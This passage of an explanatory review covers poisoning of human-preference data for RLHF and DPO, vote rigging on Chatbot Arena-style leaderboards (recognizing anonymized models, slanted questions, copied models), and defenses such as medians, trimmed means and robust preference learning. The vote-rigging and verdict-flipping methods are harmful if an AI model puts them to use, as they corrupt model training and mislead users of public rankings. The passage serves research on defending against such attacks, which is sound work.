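Theoretical work reaches a different result for an attacker who wants to impose a complete pattern of behavior on a model. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculate how many comparisons such an attacker would have to add in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. The number grows in proportion to the honest dataset, according to the summary of their result in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). The two findings are compatible, because honest comparisons on every subject count against an attacker who wants to change everything.

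### Votes on public leaderboards

Leaderboards are a more tempting target than training data, because a high rank is worth money and anyone can vote. Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, worked with researchers to find out how many votes it would take to change a model's rank. The site hides the two models' names until after the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that a chosen model's answers could still be recognized with more than 95% accuracy, which would let an attacker vote for it whenever it appeared.

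They then simulated such an attack on about 1.7 million past votes. It took 696 votes to move the second-placed model to first place and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there. Near the bottom of the table, where models had received fewer votes, 381 votes were enough to raise a model from 129th to 125th.

These figures leave out most of the attacker's work. The site picks the models at random, so an attacker who votes only when the target model appears must skip many other pairs. With those pairs included, the attacker would need about 206,000 visits to the voting page to move the fifth-placed model to the top, and 24,000 to raise the model in 129th place by four places.

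An attacker can save much of this effort by voting on the other pairs too. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated 20,000 new votes and found that a model rose about four places if the attacker rigged only the votes in which it appeared, and about ten if the attacker rigged every vote. The model could gain five places or more even if it appeared in none of the rigged votes. The two supporters of B used the same method when they lied about A and C.

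Honest voters gave little protection in this simulation. When other users cast 100,000 ordinary votes at the same time, the gain shrank by only about one place. Anonymity helped more, reducing the gain to between four and six places when the attacker could not identify the models in half of the pairs.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) connected these attacks to the Borda count and tested them on a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Manipulating less than 2% of the votes was often enough to raise a model two or three places. With about 10%, some models rose as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 could rise more than ten. Models just below a group of closely matched rivals were the easiest to move, because a small gain in score put them above several others. The main results assume that the attacker can identify the models.

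The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so if the proportions held, a 2% share would be about 100,000 votes. More honest votes therefore protect a leaderboard, although they seemed to do little against false financial news. The difference is probably that all votes on a leaderboard affect the same ranking.

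Fleisig and colleagues also describe an attack that would pass a check for dishonest voting, because every vote is sincere. Models differ in what they do well, and the people who vote also choose the questions. If enough of them ask questions that suit one model and then honestly pick the better answer, that model rises in the rankings. One model climbed from 33rd place to 18th through additional votes on questions in Hungarian, and as few as 500 votes could change some ranks.

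Companies that enter models can also distort the ranking. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen existing model raised another model by up to 15 places, because the copies gave it more easy wins than its rivals. Combining the copies with favorable questions raised one model by 45 places.

### Defenses for leaderboards

When Huang and colleagues published their results in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already limited how often people could vote, blocked bots, looked for suspicious users and discarded votes in which an answer revealed the model's name. It was adding logins and CAPTCHA tests. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without any defenses, nearly all of it for learning to recognize the models. Logins and voting limits raise the cost because the attacker needs many accounts. The site said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. All the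 figures above come from simulations.

Detecting dishonest voters is harder than making their attacks expensive. A check that compared each user's votes with the usual pattern caught crude attacks but missed attackers who imitated ordinary voters. The site could catch some imitators by publishing slightly altered scores and checking whose votes followed them, but this would make the public ranking less accurate.

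Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote for a model that was unlikely to win based on past results. Even a strict version of this filter left the attacker with a gain of six or seven places. The filter would also discard honest votes for the weaker model's answer, which would make it harder for a model that had really improved to rise.

Fleisig and colleagues knew of no leaderboard that protected against copied models or slanted questions. They suggested giving each type of question equal weight, and tested a version of the Bradley-Terry method that gives more weight to wins by strong models. The modified method cut the largest gain from copied models from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. It therefore limits extreme cases without making small manipulations harder.

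### Wanting damage and wanting a result

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Proofs in robust learning assume a poisoner who wants to do as much damage as possible and never stops. A strategic evaluator wants a particular result and gains nothing by lying once it is secure. For example, the three reviewers who wanted the panel of ten to approve a system needed to add only six points between them to raise the average to 6. Most attackers in the poisoning experiments also wanted a particular result, such as longer answers, but the researchers gave them a fixed number of corrupted comparisons and measured how far they could get toward it.

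Strategic evaluators often want a result that some sincere evaluators also like. The two supporters of B succeeded because the other three had ranked B second. They could not have made C win, since C could have earned at most 4 points and A would have had at least 6.

Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for direct preference optimization in a simplified class of models. The attacker in their analysis has a target model in mind and wants to flip as few verdicts as possible:

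number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β

Here ‖g‖ measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target, and β is a setting of the training method. Each verdict the attacker flips can cancel at most 2β of that pull. If honest training would already produce the target, ‖g‖ is zero and the attacker needs no flips. A larger ‖g‖ requires more flips, and some targets cannot be reached with any number of flips.

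Strategic evaluators may thus do less harm than a poisoner with the same number of reports, but they may need fewer reports to get what they want. A small change can still have large consequences when a decision depends on a threshold, as the panel's did.

Worst-case figures overstate the danger from evaluators who act alone. Nika and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the training setup, and Wang and colleagues chose which verdicts to flip from the whole dataset. A paid evaluator sees only the comparisons the developer assigns and seldom knows what the others have said. Evaluators with opposite agendas also cancel out some of each other's lies. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that even one strategic labeler can ruin the learned policy in the worst case, but random flips in *SAFER* made almost no difference. Most evaluators' opportunities to do damage fall between these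 two cases.

Collusion removes many of these limits. If only one supporter of B had ranked A last, A and B would have tied at 7 points, so the two supporters had to act together for B to win outright. A company that paid people to vote for its model could give them all the same instructions and track the ranking. It would also have no obvious point to stop, since rivals keep releasing new models. Huang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to keep out an attacker who can afford to hire many real people.

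One person with many accounts can influence pooled feedback as much as a group can, and on a narrow topic a single account may be enough. A hundred ratings are few for a popular chatbot but could easily outnumber the honest ratings on an obscure subject. In both cases, the figures for a coordinated attacker are a reasonable guide to the risk, even if the developer has good reason to think nearly all its evaluators are sincere.

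## Limiting the influence of any one evaluator

A developer who can't tell strategic evaluators from sincere ones can still choose an aggregation rule that lets each evaluator move the result only a little. Statisticians call this robust aggregation. They often describe a rule by its breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted reports that can move the result arbitrarily far. On a scale with no upper limit, a single report can raise a mean without limit, however many people take part.

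A trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest, so it breaks down only when k + 1 reports are corrupt. The median is the middle report, or the average of the middle two, and it breaks down only when half the reports are corrupt. If dishonest evaluators outnumber honest ones, the developer needs outside information to tell the two groups apart. For example, *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses one trusted annotator.

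### What the median limits

The panel of ten, which releases a system if the combined score is at least 6, shows how these rules differ.

| Rule | All ten honest | Three highest scorers report 10 | Three low scorers report 10 | Corrupt reports needed for breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.4 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 1 |
| Mean without the top and bottom two | 5.33 | 5.83 | 7.17 | 3 |
| Mean without the top and bottom three | 5.25 | 5.25 | 7 | 4 |
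| Median | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If the three reviewers with honest scores of 7, 7 and 8 all report 10, the median stays at 5 because their scores were already above it. Dropping the three highest and three lowest scores before averaging also removes the exaggeration, but dropping only two at each end leaves one inflated score in the average.

In the fourth column, a sponsor has persuaded three reviewers whose honest scores are 4, 4 and 5 to report 10. Their scores move from the lower half of the panel to the upper half, and all four rules now result in release. The median protects the panel from reviewers who exaggerate the opinion they already hold, but much less from reviewers who report the opposite of what they think.

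A median limits how many places a group of reviewers can move the result in the ordered list of honest scores. Three reviewers can move it by at most three places, which on this panel means from a score of 5 to a score of 7. On a divided panel, moving the median even one place can change the score a lot. If the honest scores were five 2s, one 3 and four 9s, the median would be 2.5, and a single reviewer who changed a 2 to a 10 would raise it to 6.

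For a large group, if a share ε of the reports are false and all of them are very high, the median lands at this point in the distribution of honest reports:

honest percentile = 50 / (1 − ε)

With 10% false reports, the median is the 56th percentile of the honest ones, which may be close to the true middle. With 30% it is the 71st percentile, and with 45% the 91st. The median can therefore be inaccurate well before half the reports are false, even though its breakdown point is one half. Much of the theory assumes that the share of false reports stays a fixed distance below one half, so it doesn't cover shares very close to that limit. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) extends the analysis of the best achievable error to the full range.

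### How much to trim

Trimming is common, for example when sports officials drop the judges' highest and lowest scores. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove that it is the best possible rule in one setting. In their model, n experts each answer yes or no to a factual question, and k of them are adversaries who know the right answer, see everyone else's reports and can collude. The truthful experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in ways the designer doesn't know.

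Guo and Kong measure a rule by its regret, which is how much larger its expected error is than that of an ideal aggregator who sees only the truthful reports and knows how they are correlated. They look for the rule with the smallest regret in the worst case. If error means the absolute distance from the truth, and there aren't too many adversaries, the best rule is to drop the k lowest and k highest reports and average the rest. When x experts say yes, this gives

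estimate = (x − k) / (n − 2k)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If seven of ten experts say yes and two may be adversaries, the estimate is 5/6, or 83%, whereas the plain average is 70%.

How many adversaries this rule can tolerate depends on how accurate the honest experts are. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be right. If honest experts are right 80% of the time, regret under Guo and Kong's formulas is 0.20 with no adversaries, 0.27 when adversaries make up 20% of the experts, and 0.35 at 30%. At 37.5% it reaches 0.5, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. If honest experts are right only 60% of the time, regret reaches 0.5 when about 17% of the experts are adversaries. The breakdown point of a trimmed mean or median does not depend on the evaluators' accuracy, so it can make a poorly informed panel look safer than it is.

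The designer also has to know k, and regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the designer's estimate of it. Under squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the best rule gives less extreme estimates. With 80% accuracy and 20% adversaries, they always stay between 27% and 73%. This rule also requires the designer to know how accurate the experts are and how likely each answer was beforehand. Without that knowledge, no rule does better in the worst case than always answering 50%.

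Guo and Kong tested their rules on 100 image classifiers and added adversaries that always contradicted the majority. Their rule for squared error did best, although a simple majority vote came close because the classifiers were so accurate. Plain averaging got much worse as the number of adversaries grew. But when only a few adversaries answered at random, averaging beat the optimal rule, which was too cautious for such a mild threat.

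### Reports with several dimensions

An evaluator's opinion often has more than one part. Suppose three evaluators each divide 100% of the weight among helpfulness, safety and brevity, and each gives all of it to a different quality, so their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A coordinate-wise median takes the median weight for each quality separately and returns (0, 0, 0), which gives no weight to any quality.

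The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Here it gives each quality a third of the weight. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) discusses this example and describes the rule as a tug of war, with the geometric median at the point where the forces balance. Each person pulls toward their own report with the same force, however far away it is, so a colluding minority can't move the result wherever they like.

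Evaluators can still gain by lying under the geometric median when there are two or more dimensions. With only one, it is the ordinary median, and nobody can bring the result closer to their ideal by misreporting it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule α-strategyproof if honesty never leaves a person more than 1 + α times as far from their ideal as their best lie would. They prove that the geometric median doesn't meet this standard for any value of α, so there is no general limit on the relative gain. In their simplest example, a voter who is honest ends up about 1.15 times as far from their ideal as they would by lying.

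The worst cases require the liar's ideal to lie in a very precise place, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect strong incentives to lie to be rare. They also prove a limit for large groups. If many other people's reports come independently from a smooth distribution with at least five dimensions, then with high probability the possible gain is close to at most

α = max over directions u of ‖Hu‖ / (uᵀHu) − 1

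Here u is a vector of length 1, and H is a matrix that describes how quickly the average distance to the reports rises as the result moves away from the geometric median in each direction. If the average distance rises equally fast in every direction, α is zero. If it rises four times as fast in the steepest direction as in the flattest, α is between 0.25 and 3.

People's reports are most spread out along the flattest directions, so polarization gives voters more to gain by lying. A strategic voter does best by reporting something closer to the main line of disagreement, which makes the reports look even more polarized and gives the next voter more reason to lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this cycle could leave the most divisive issue as the only one that affects the result. They propose reducing every voter's influence along polarized directions, but leave open whether the right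 correction always exists and how to calculate it.

The coordinate-wise median better resists lies by a single evaluator, although a group may still gain by lying together. A developer may therefore have to choose between a rule that discourages individual lies and one that always returns a sensible compromise.

### Robust preference learning

When evaluators compare answers rather than report a number or a list of weights, a developer can't take the median of their judgments. Researchers in robust preference learning instead change how a model learns from the comparisons. They assume that a share ε of the comparisons is corrupt and try to recover the preferences behind the rest.

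Methods for learning from corrupted feedback differ in how they model the corruption. The mildest assumption is that each verdict flips at random with a known probability. *SquareχPO* (2025) also allows flips that aren't random. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), an adversary sees each honest verdict before deciding whether to flip it, up to a fixed total, and the learner can't check a verdict by asking for it again. The last two models are closer to what a strategic evaluator does, but according to *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), standard methods that guard against worst-case data tend to be overly conservative.

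*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) adapts the trimmed mean to comparisons. The method fits a reward model, drops the share ε of comparisons that fit it worst, refits the model to the rest, and repeats until the fit barely improves. If the data cover every kind of behavior well, the loss in performance grows roughly in proportion to ε. With patchier data, the paper's best bound on the loss grows with the square root of ε, which is 10% when ε is 1%. The paper tests the method only in preliminary simulations of a simple grid world.

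Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison but limit the effect of those that contradict the model. They add a correction δ to the Bradley-Terry formula for each comparison:

P(chosen over rejected) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ))]

A positive δ lets the model explain a surprising verdict without changing its rewards. Since this could excuse any verdict at all, the method charges a penalty of λ times δ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Training then repeats three steps:

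1. Take a comparison and calculate the chosen answer's lead, r(chosen) − r(rejected), under the current rewards.
2. Set δ to ln(1/λ − 1) minus that lead, or to zero if the result is negative.
3. Adjust the reward model slightly to make the verdict more probable, holding δ fixed.

With λ = 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so δ is positive only when the model gives a higher score to the answer that the evaluator rejected. If the chosen answer's score is 2 lower, δ is 2, and the formula gives both answers an equal probability of being chosen.

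The correction caps the pull of any single comparison on the rewards at λ. In ordinary training, the pull is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice, so the most surprising verdicts pull hardest. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that a cap is not enough. They prove that in direct preference optimization and four variants of it, even an extremely implausible verdict keeps some influence. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the usual pull by the model's probability for the recorded choice raised to a power γ, so a verdict's influence approaches zero as it becomes less plausible.

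| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Ordinary pull | Bukharin and colleagues, λ = 0.5 | Fujisawa and colleagues, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In the last column, verdicts on close comparisons have the most influence. A strategic evaluator who lies only when two answers are nearly equal would therefore keep much of their influence. Fujisawa and colleagues assume this problem does not arise, because their method for detecting false verdicts requires a well-trained model to assign those verdicts very low probability.

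### Error bounds and experiments

Bukharin and colleagues prove a limit on the squared error of the learned rewards in a simplified setting with a finite number of prompts and answers:

squared error ≤ K × (4s + Cm) / n

Here n is the number of comparisons, s is the number of corrupt ones, m is the number of possible prompt-answer pairs, and K and C are constants. The part that depends on m shrinks as the developer collects more data. The other part shrinks only if s grows more slowly than n, as it would if an attacker could submit only a fixed number of false comparisons. But if 5% of a developer's evaluators are strategic, hiring more people from the same pool leaves s/n at about 5%.

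Their experiments on simulated robots show both the value and the limits of the robust method. The researchers scored each robot relative to one trained on the true reward, which would score 1. When the simulated evaluators made ordinary errors, mostly on close comparisons, the method raised a four-legged robot's score from 0.67 to 0.85 at a medium level of noise. In another test, the researchers flipped the clearest comparisons, which is nearer to what a saboteur would do. At the highest level, about a quarter of the verdicts were flipped, and a running robot scored 0.09 with ordinary training and 0.21 with the robust method, both too low for the robot to be much use.

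Bukharin and colleagues also trained Llama-2 7B on existing human comparisons without adding errors. The trained model's answers beat those of the starting model 64% of the time in dialogue and 62% in summarization, compared with 60% and 58% for ordinary direct preference optimization. The method marked 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarization comparisons as suspect.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, deal with the case in which the corrupt share stays fixed. They give each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and assume that

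P(recorded verdict) = w × P(true preference agrees) + (1 − w) × P(true preference disagrees)

A verdict with a weight of 1 counts fully in training, one with a weight of one half has no effect, and one with a weight of 0 teaches the model the opposite. Verdicts that match the model's prediction keep a weight of exactly 1, and the weight falls only when the prediction strongly contradicts the verdict. For a simplified linear model, Luo and colleagues prove that the method can learn the right direction of preference and identify clearly flipped verdicts, provided that the first, uncorrected fit already points roughly the right way.

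They then flipped up to 30% of nearly 20,000 comparisons at random and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how often a separate reward model rated its answers better than those of a model trained by ordinary direct preference optimization on unflipped data.

| Verdicts flipped | Ordinary method | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
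| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

The new method won more than half the time even when no comparisons were flipped, so part of its advantage does not come from catching false verdicts. It down-weighted only about 30% of the flipped comparisons, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At best, half of the comparisons it down-weighted were flipped.

Luo and colleagues show that some of this confusion is unavoidable. If a verdict is equally likely to be honest or flipped, even a method given the true rewards would misjudge a single verdict with probability 1/(1 + exp(d)), where d is the true difference in reward. Lies are therefore hardest to catch when the comparison is close, with an error rate of 27% for a difference of 1 and 12% for a difference of 2.

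Random flips are also easier to handle than flips that serve an agenda. If a minority of evaluators always lies about one kind of answer, their labels can skew the new method's first fit, and it then treats the honest verdicts as suspicious. In simulations where the flips depended on a feature of the answers, the error in the learned direction was 0.59 for the ordinary method and 0.57 for the new one, compared with 0.15 when the labels were correct. The new method therefore offers little protection against the evaluators most likely to have a goal.

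Following each person across many comparisons gives a developer more evidence of how reliable that person is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns a trust score for each expert. The method learned to reverse the verdicts of an expert who always lied, but it only gave less weight to the verdicts of one who lied some of the time.

### The cost to sincere minorities

Robust rules discount unusual reports, but sincere people sometimes have unusual opinions because they know something that others don't. Suppose that five of ten reviewers score a system 6 and four score it 7. The tenth, the only microbiologist on the panel, finds that it gives dangerous help with pathogens and scores it 0. The mean is 5.8, which blocks the release. The median is 6 and the mean without the top and bottom three scores is 6.25, so either robust rule would release a system that the best-informed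 reviewer considers unsafe.

Defenders of the median can reply that it doesn't ignore her. If she had reported 7, the median would have been 6.5, so her vote still lowered it by half a point. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a similar case for the geometric median, which they consider fair because everyone pulls with equal force. These rules remove the extra influence that comes from holding an extreme position. A mean would give that influence to both the microbiologist and a competitor's employee who scored the system 0 to delay it.

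For a factual claim, the developer can get around this problem by asking for evidence, which the competitor's employee would not have. The microbiologist can show the other reviewers what she found, and they can then revise their scores or stop the release regardless of the average score.

Evidence helps less when people sincerely want different things. Suppose nine evaluators prefer answer A and one prefers B. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training predicts a preference for A 90% of the time, which matches the votes. With Bukharin and colleagues' correction and λ = 0.5, the prediction rises to about 94%, because the method limits the influence of the one vote for B. The students who wanted the admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant were already losing under the ordinary method, and a correction like this would make them lose by more.

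Rules that choose among several options can eliminate a minority's choice. Guo and Kong give an example in which ten experts choose one option, five choose another and two choose a third. To guard against three adversaries, their rule removes three votes from each option and picks at random from the remaining votes. The third option then has no chance of winning, even if both its supporters were honest.

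Removing unusual verdicts can improve the trained model on average, but a better average can hide a worse result for a minority. Fujisawa and colleagues found that removing them improved results for several training methods on a widely used dataset from Anthropic. Earlier studies they cite found that more than 25% of the feedback in that dataset is inconsistent. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves learning only outside the areas it treats as outliers. AI judges scored their language experiments and those of Luo and colleagues, so the reported gains show only that the models' answers scored higher with those judges.

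A more cautious approach is to treat a flag as a reason to look again. Luo and colleagues point out that determining how reliable a particular comparison is requires repeated annotations or further assumptions. Asking several more people about the flagged comparisons would expose many careless errors and cost much less than re-annotating the whole dataset. It would also show how many people share the unusual preference, but not whether they are sincere.

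## Finding reliable evaluators from patterns of agreement

Medians and trimmed means treat all evaluators alike. A developer who has many reports from each evaluator can also give more weight to those whose reports agree with one another. But evaluators who collude can make their reports agree too.

Suppose nine evaluators each pick the best two of six answers. Three sincere evaluators pick A and B. Three colluders pick C and D, another three pick E and F, and both groups add a few deliberate mistakes so that their reports look as natural as the sincere ones. The members of each group agree with one another equally well. Relabeling the answers would turn any group's reports into any other's, so a method that uses only the reports can do no better than picking one of the three groups at random.

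Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) use this symmetry argument in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* to explain why an overseer must judge some items personally when reliable evaluators are a minority. If the overseer looks at A, C and E and finds that only A is good, that breaks the tie.

When sincere evaluators are a majority and broadly agree, colluders can't match their numbers. But sincere evaluators may disagree with each other. If 60% of evaluators are sincere but split evenly between two views, the 40% who collude form the largest bloc.

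### How a few checks can sort a large crowd

Steinhardt and colleagues designed a method for an overseer who wants to pick the best items from a large collection, such as the best answers for training a model. Quality runs from 0 to 1. At least a share α of the evaluators are reliable, and the rest may lie and collude, knowing exactly how the reliable ones behave. The overseer wants the top share β of the items and will accept a set whose average quality is up to ε lower than that of the true top items. The method has five steps:

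1. The overseer gives each evaluator a random set of items to rate.
2. A computer fills in a table with a row for each evaluator and a column for each item. An entry near 1 means that the evaluator would probably put the item in their top share β, even if they never rated it.
3. After the evaluators have finished, the overseer rates a few random items.
4. The computer scores each row by adding up the overseer's ratings of the items that the row favors.
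5. The computer averages the best-scoring share α of the rows and selects items according to that average.

In the second step, the evaluators' ratings overlap too little to compare directly. If there are 10,000 items and each evaluator rates 50, two evaluators have on average only a quarter of an item in common. The computer instead looks for a table of low rank, in which every row can be made by mixing a few basic rows in different proportions. Reliable evaluators agree about the best items, so their completed rows should be nearly identical. If a fraction α of evaluators are reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate groups as large as theirs. With 20% reliable, the overseer has to choose among no more than five such groups, however many people took part.

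Finding the table of lowest rank is computationally hard, so the method limits the nuclear norm, a related quantity that is easier to work with. For n evaluators and m items, the limit is

nuclear norm ≤ (2 / αε) × √(αβnm)

The square root is the nuclear norm of the reliable rows alone. The limit must be at least 1/α times larger, because colluders could submit 1/α relabeled copies of those rows. The remaining factor, 2/ε, reduces the colluders' influence over how the computer fills in the reliable rows.

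Each row can also include at most a fraction β of the items. Without this limit, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items and the lowest marks to the rest would have more influence than an honest evaluator who gave high marks to only 10%.

With equal numbers of evaluators and items, the method succeeds with 99% probability if the numbers of ratings are at least of this order:

each evaluator: 1 / (βα³ε⁴)

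overseer: log(1/αβε) / (βε²)

| Change | Work for each evaluator | Work for the overseer, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many reliable evaluators (α) | 8 times more | No change |
| Half the permitted loss of quality (ε) | 16 times more | 4 times more |
| Half as many items to select (β) | 2 times more | 2 times more |
| Twice as many evaluators and items | No change | No change |

The last row is the most appealing result, since an overseer could check a collection of ten million items with no more work than one of a million. The evaluators' bound is much less practical. If half the evaluators are reliable and the overseer wants the top 10% of items with a loss of at most 0.1, the formula gives 800,000 ratings per evaluator, before any constant factor, while the overseer's formula gives a few thousand. Steinhardt and colleagues say the evaluators' bound can probably be improved.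 They suggest that a tighter bound might be achievable, which would reduce the 800,000 ratings to about 700.

### What reliable evaluators must have in common

The guarantee depends on reliable evaluators ranking items in roughly the same order as the overseer. They may be harsher or more lenient than the overseer, and they may often be wrong. For example, if each item is either good or bad and each evaluator agrees with the overseer 60% of the time, the method still works, but the limit on its error is three times as high as for evaluators whose average ratings match the overseer's exactly. Lowering the limit to the same level would take 81 times as many ratings from each evaluator.

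The method finds people who agree with the overseer, who are not necessarily the sincere ones. The students who wanted the admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant would count as unreliable if the overseer did not share their view. An expert overseer reduces this problem for factual questions, but on questions of preference, the overseer's taste decides which group's view prevails.

The guarantee also requires reliable evaluators to make independent errors, though it holds however much colluders coordinate. If 25 honest people each misjudge an item 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 30% of the time. Honest errors stop being independent when evaluators discuss their answers or consult the same language model.

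If most honest evaluators share a bias, such as favoring longer answers, their average ratings no longer rank answers in the overseer's order, and collecting more ratings will not correct this. The overseer's checks can reveal the bias only if the overseer does not share it.

### Gold questions

Many developers check evaluators one at a time with gold questions. For example, a developer might mix 20 of them into a batch of two-way comparisons and keep everyone who gets at least 14 right. An evaluator who is right 80% of the time has a 91% chance of passing, while someone who clicks at random has a 6% chance. Unlike peer comparisons, this test works even if nearly everyone is careless.

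However, Steinhardt and colleagues point out that gold questions make little sense for tasks with many equally good responses, such as drawing an interesting picture. Gold questions may also fail if evaluators collude, as students who grade one another might. Evaluators who see the same questions could share the answers, so the developer has to keep writing new ones.

Gold questions are also impractical when members of the public compare answers to their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025) note in *Users as Annotators* that a platform can't choose what its users ask or make them judge the same answers twice, and that having experts review every prompt would cost too much.

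Their alternative is to produce the two answers with two different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answers more often, while users who click at random should choose each model half the time. Cai and Li write this as

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. If μ is 70%, a fully attentive user will pick the stronger model about 70 times in 100 comparisons and a random clicker about 50 times, with both counts typically varying by about five either way. After only ten comparisons, the expected counts are seven and five, and chance could easily hide the difference.

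We can't always tell from users' choices alone who is attentive. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive if μ is 60%, or mostly guessing if μ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by asking engineers or language experts to judge a few tens of comparisons. A small number of outside judgments also resolves the ambiguity in the symmetry argument.

This method is meant to detect careless users. Someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would look inattentive, and someone with an agenda on one topic could look very attentive by answering honestly on all the others.

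### Estimating reliability without an answer key

When several people judge the same comparisons, a developer can estimate how reliable each of them is without gold questions. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) model each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the annotator is to report "first answer", "tie" or "second answer" for each possible true preference. Someone who avoids taking sides, for example, would have high probabilities in the "tie" column.

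Nobody knows the true preferences, so the method, called expectation-maximization, alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current confusion matrices to calculate the probability of each possible true preference for every comparison.
2. Use these probabilities to recalculate how often each annotator reports the truth and how often they make each kind of error.

The computer repeats the steps until the numbers stop changing. Suppose that one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, prefers A, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, prefer B. Assume also that ties are impossible and that A and B were equally likely to be better before anyone voted. The weight for A is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is 0.144 / 0.180, or 80%, even though B won the vote.

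Huang and colleagues then average the chances of a correct report in each annotator's matrix to get a reliability score. They use these scores to measure how much reliable annotators agree about a comparison, and give comparisons with more agreement more weight in training. The adjustment is moderate, since even an evenly split comparison keeps half of the maximum weight.

This approach assumes that each comparison has one true preference and estimates it largely from agreement among annotators. If most annotators collude, their shared answer can become the estimated truth, and the honest annotators can end up with low scores. The multiplication in the example also assumes that annotators make errors independently. If the two annotators who chose B had both copied the same chatbot, their answers would still count as two independent pieces of evidence.

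A strategic evaluator can also act alone. Hao and Duan (2026) prove in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that common forms of this method reward people for moving their reports toward the majority, so an evaluator can gain influence by predicting what others will say. The score then measures conformity, and evaluators who notice something the majority missed lose influence.

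### Weights learned from a track record

Developers can avoid rewarding conformity if they later find out which reports were right. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose giving every evaluator an equal weight at first and updating it after each round. An evaluator reports the probability that the first answer is better, and the developer later observes an outcome of 1 or 0. The update is

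new weight = old weight × (1 − a × average squared error)

where a is a small positive number. All the weights fall over time, but those of accurate evaluators fall more slowly, so their share of the total grows.

Squared error makes honest reporting the best way to keep a high weight. Someone who thinks the first answer has a 60% chance of being better expects an error of 0.24 if they report 60%, and 0.40 if they exaggerate and report 100%. Other scoring rules can reward exaggeration. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, an evaluator gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for a report within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The same person would expect a weight of 0.3 for an honest report and 0.6 for reporting 80% or more.

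Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, which is the developer's total squared error minus that of the most accurate single evaluator. With N evaluators and T rounds, they prove that

regret ≤ 3 × √(T ln N / 2)

Regret therefore grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round approaches zero. With simple averaging or a median, regret can grow in proportion to T, because neither rule uses earlier rounds to identify reliable evaluators.

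The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 100 evaluators, it limits the average regret per round to 0.46 after 100 rounds, 0.14 after 1,000 and 0.05 after 10,000. A developer who always guessed 50% would have an average squared error of only 0.25. If a round lasts a week, as in Hao and Duan's example, 1,000 rounds take 19 years. Learning may be much faster than this worst case. In Hao and Duan's 2024 simulation with five invented labelers, the weights came to reflect the labelers' accuracy within 100 rounds.

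Someone also has to observe the outcomes. In the 2026 paper's navigation example, drivers report congestion and road sensors later show who was right. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. Their 2024 paper relies on customers' experience with the trained model, which can show what customers liked but is weaker evidence of whether an answer was true or safe.

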